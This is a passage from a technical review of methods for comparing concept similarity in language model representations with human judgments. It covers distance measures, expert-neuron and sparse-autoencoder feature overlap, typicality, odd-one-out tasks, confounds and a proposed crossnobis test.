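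A likely reason is that Euclidean distance depends on how often and how strongly the panel used a descriptor. Suppose the panel's average ratings of four odours were (4, 4, 0, 0) for *fruity*, (1, 1, 0, 0) for *lemon* and (0, 0, 1, 0) for *tar*. The Euclidean distance is 4.2 between *fruity* and *lemon* but only 1.7 between *lemon* and *tar*, because *lemon* and *tar* are both rarely used and so lie close to zero. The cosine distances are 0 and 1, which fits the meanings of the words. Cosine distance works better here because it ignores the length of the rating vectors, which mostly reflects how widely a descriptor applies. A researcher who had tried only Euclidean distance would have concluded that the models know almost nothing about how smells relate.

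### Overlap between sets of neurons or features

Similarity can also be measured by counting the neurons two concepts share. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for "expert neurons" in three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. For each word, they had another model write 400 sentences about the concept and drew 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They scored every neuron by how well its activation alone separated the two sets, using average precision, which is 1 for perfect separation. Neurons scoring above a threshold were the concept's experts. The similarity of two concepts was the number of experts they shared divided by the number that belonged to either.

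They compared this measure with human ratings for 1,000 word pairs from the MEN dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, the rank correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for the models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Agreement between people was 0.84. The cosine similarity of the words' final-layer hidden states never correlated with the ratings above 0.25.

Overlap's advantage over cosine comes from the information that went into the measure, not from the formula. The expert sets draw on 400 sentences per concept and on neurons throughout the model, while the cosines use the vector of a single word at the final layer, where the shared offset and outlier dimensions are often large. Fedzechkina and colleagues also computed the cosine between two concepts' full lists of neuron scores, without any threshold, and it matched the human ratings about as well as overlap did.

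In a pilot study with GPT-2, two expert sets for the same concept, found from different samples of sentences, had an overlap of about 0.8. The measured distance from a concept to itself is therefore about 0.2 instead of zero, which resembles the noise bias of a plug-in distance. A high threshold also causes a floor effect, because small models have so few experts that many pairs of concepts share none and all have an overlap of zero. Even a threshold of 0.5 excludes some neurons with a real but weak link to the concept, since a neuron with no information would average about 0.29 with 400 sentences about the concept and 1,000 others.

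### Category boundaries and typical members

Shani and colleagues used two tests to show, as described earlier, that models recover human categories but largely miss typicality. The first test clustered the items by their vectors and scored the match with human categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Fixed input vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The second test ranked the items in each category by their cosine similarity to the category's name and compared the ranking with people's. BERT reached 0.38 on the input vectors, while most models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input vectors.

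The contrast between these two results is harder to interpret because they use different measures. The clustering method groups items by straight-line distance to the centre of a cluster, while the typicality test uses the cosine with the vector for a single word. In prototype theory, the account of categories behind these datasets, a typical bird is close to the centre of the category, but the vector for the word *bird* need not be there, because people use *bird* and *robin* in different sentences. Fedzechkina and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia, where *vehicle* overlapped less with its members than *motorcycle* did with *bicycle*.

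A fairer test would measure each item's distance from the average vector of its category's other members. Xu and colleagues used such averages to predict the categories of 962 objects in 23 categories. They left out one object at a time and assigned it to the category with the nearest average, which was correct 90.6% of the time. This confirms that the vectors capture category boundaries, but the researchers did not compare the distances with typicality ratings.

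Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis with a measure based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Researchers can interpret many of these features. The similarity of two words is the proportion of their active features that they share. If the features correspond to properties such as "has wings", this overlap might match human typicality better than cosine similarity does.

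In the main test, on the very small model Gemma 3 270M, feature overlap recovered category boundaries no better than the cosine of hidden states, and in many settings its best score was below that of the input vectors. Its correlations with typicality varied around zero for most categories. The overlaps were closer to the model's own cosines than to people's rankings.

The conclusion is therefore the same under a second measure, but both measures compare each item with the category's name, so they could agree even if the name is the wrong reference point. Results for single categories are also weak evidence because the dataset has only about 31 items per category. With that many items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

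A further experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests why feature overlap performs poorly. They compared the features active at a noun with and without preceding adjectives, as in *yellow shovel* and *shovel*. Some of the noun's features switched off when adjectives came before it, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should keep those features while gaining new ones. This lowers the overlap between two descriptions that people would consider almost the same concept.

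Overlap between expert neurons matched people's ratings of word pairs well, while overlap between active features hardly matched their typicality ratings. Typicality is much harder to match because it requires fine distinctions among birds or vegetables, whereas word pairs can range from unrelated to nearly synonymous. Bolik and colleagues also took each word's features from a single short sentence, while each set of expert neurons drew on hundreds.

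### Tasks that need only the order of distances

A model's choices in the triplet and odd-one-out tasks described earlier depend only on the order of the distances, so squaring every distance, doubling it or adding the same constant to it doesn't change the choices.

Much of the noise bias cancels as well. For an anchor a and two options b and c, with the same within-concept variance V, the expected difference between the plug-in squared distances is

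true difference + V × (1/n_b − 1/n_c)

where n_b and n_c are the numbers of texts for the two options. The anchor's own error adds V/n_a to both distances and drops out. Only the difference between the options' text counts matters.

That difference can still reverse a choice. Suppose the anchor is *cat* and the true squared distances are 30 to *meow* and 64 to *rat*, so the model chooses *meow*, as most people did in the 2025 triplet study described earlier. If V is 4,096 and there are 100 texts each for *cat* and *meow* but 2,000 for *rat*, the plug-in distances average 112 to *meow* and 107 to *rat*, and the model appears to choose *rat*. In an odd-one-out task, the same bias inflates a rare item's distances to both of the others and makes it look like the odd one. Cross-validation removes this bias, though random error can still flip close decisions.

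Triplets also don't help when a measure gets the order of the distances wrong. In the earlier example with four emotions, joy is closer to calm than to sadness by Euclidean distance, as it is for people. By raw cosine distance, which depends on where the origin is, joy is closer to sadness (0.01) than to calm (0.09). Saturation causes a different problem, because if a classifier separates the anchor perfectly from both options, the two distances tie and the measure doesn't predict a choice.

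Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on more than 450,000 odd-one-out choices from the THINGS collection, which people made by looking at pictures. The model matched 52.4% of individual choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Chance is 33.3%, and the noise ceiling, based on agreement between people, is 67.7%. The model covered about 56% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and FastText about 30%. The model failed most often when people relied on colour, followed by texture and shape. It was given only written descriptions, so part of this gap comes from missing information that no distance measure could supply.

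### A better distance does not remove a confound

Two dissimilarity matrices can match because both reflect one broad property. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models Is Implicitly Driven by a Concreteness Effect* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments of concrete nouns, such as *table*, and abstract nouns, such as *justice*, with language models' representations. The judgments and representations were significantly aligned, but the alignment depended substantially on concreteness and not on the other word properties tested.

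Suppose a study uses 50 concrete and 50 abstract nouns, and both people and the model place mixed pairs farther apart than pairs of the same kind. If this distinction explains 40% of the variance in each dissimilarity matrix and the remaining variance is unrelated, the two matrices correlate at 0.40, even though the human and model dissimilarities are unrelated within the concrete nouns and within the abstract nouns.

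If a less noisy distance reduces the random variation in the model's matrix, so that concreteness explains 60% of its variance, the correlation rises to √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, even though the model's concepts are no more similar to human concepts. Computing the correlation separately for concrete and abstract nouns would show the problem, as would controlling for a matrix of differences in concreteness.

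The objects in THINGS are all concrete, so concreteness cannot explain Xu and colleagues' results for them, but other broad distinctions could. Xu and colleagues' map of the model's concepts separates natural and living things from man-made ones, and a model could score well above chance on odd-one-out choices using little more than that distinction.

### What a test with crossnobis would cost

None of these studies used the crossnobis distance, and several could not have with the data they had. A fixed input vector has no within-concept variation, and neither does the representation of a word that the model reads in only one sentence. Without several texts per concept, a researcher cannot split the data into independent halves or estimate the within-concept covariance matrix.

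Schiekiera and colleagues' data come closest to what is needed. They include 50 natural sentences for each of 5,000 nouns, or 250,000 texts per model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so storing one hidden state per text at two bytes per number would take about 2 gigabytes per layer, or 66 gigabytes in total. If each noun's sentences were split into halves of 25, the pooled covariance would be estimated from 240,000 independent deviations, or almost 60 per dimension. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would lie between about 0.76 and 1.28, so the matrix would need little regularisation.

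Filling the matrix is cheap. After whitening, let G be the table of inner products between every noun's mean in one half and every noun's mean in the other. The crossnobis distance between nouns i and j is then

G_ii + G_jj − G_ij − G_ji

One matrix multiplication therefore gives all 12.5 million distances for a layer.

With 50 sentences per noun, noise would add about 164 on average to every squared plug-in Mahalanobis distance. The crossnobis distance between two nouns that the model did not distinguish would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 5 if the dimensions vary independently after whitening. All nouns have the same number of sentences, so removing the bias might change the order of the pairs only slightly. Any larger change would probably come from dividing by the within-concept variation. Researchers could compare the result with human judgments without new experiments,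 using the SimLex-999 and MTurk-771 ratings for the pairs whose words are in the vocabulary.

Objects would take more computing, because they need new texts. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that finding experts in the largest Pythia model takes about 136 seconds per concept. At that rate, the 1,854 THINGS objects would take about 70 hours one after another. Half of their sentences about each concept were short stories and half were factual statements. Cross-validation could use the stories as one half and the facts as the other, so that the distance would count a difference between two concepts only if it appeared in both kinds of text.

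Words with several meanings would complicate the test. Shani and colleagues counted 28 dictionary senses for *block*, and 50 natural sentences would mix several of them. The mean would then lie between senses, and differences between senses would count as within-concept variation. Describing one meaning in many ways would vary the wording while keeping the sense fixed. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale, with three extra descriptions per object.
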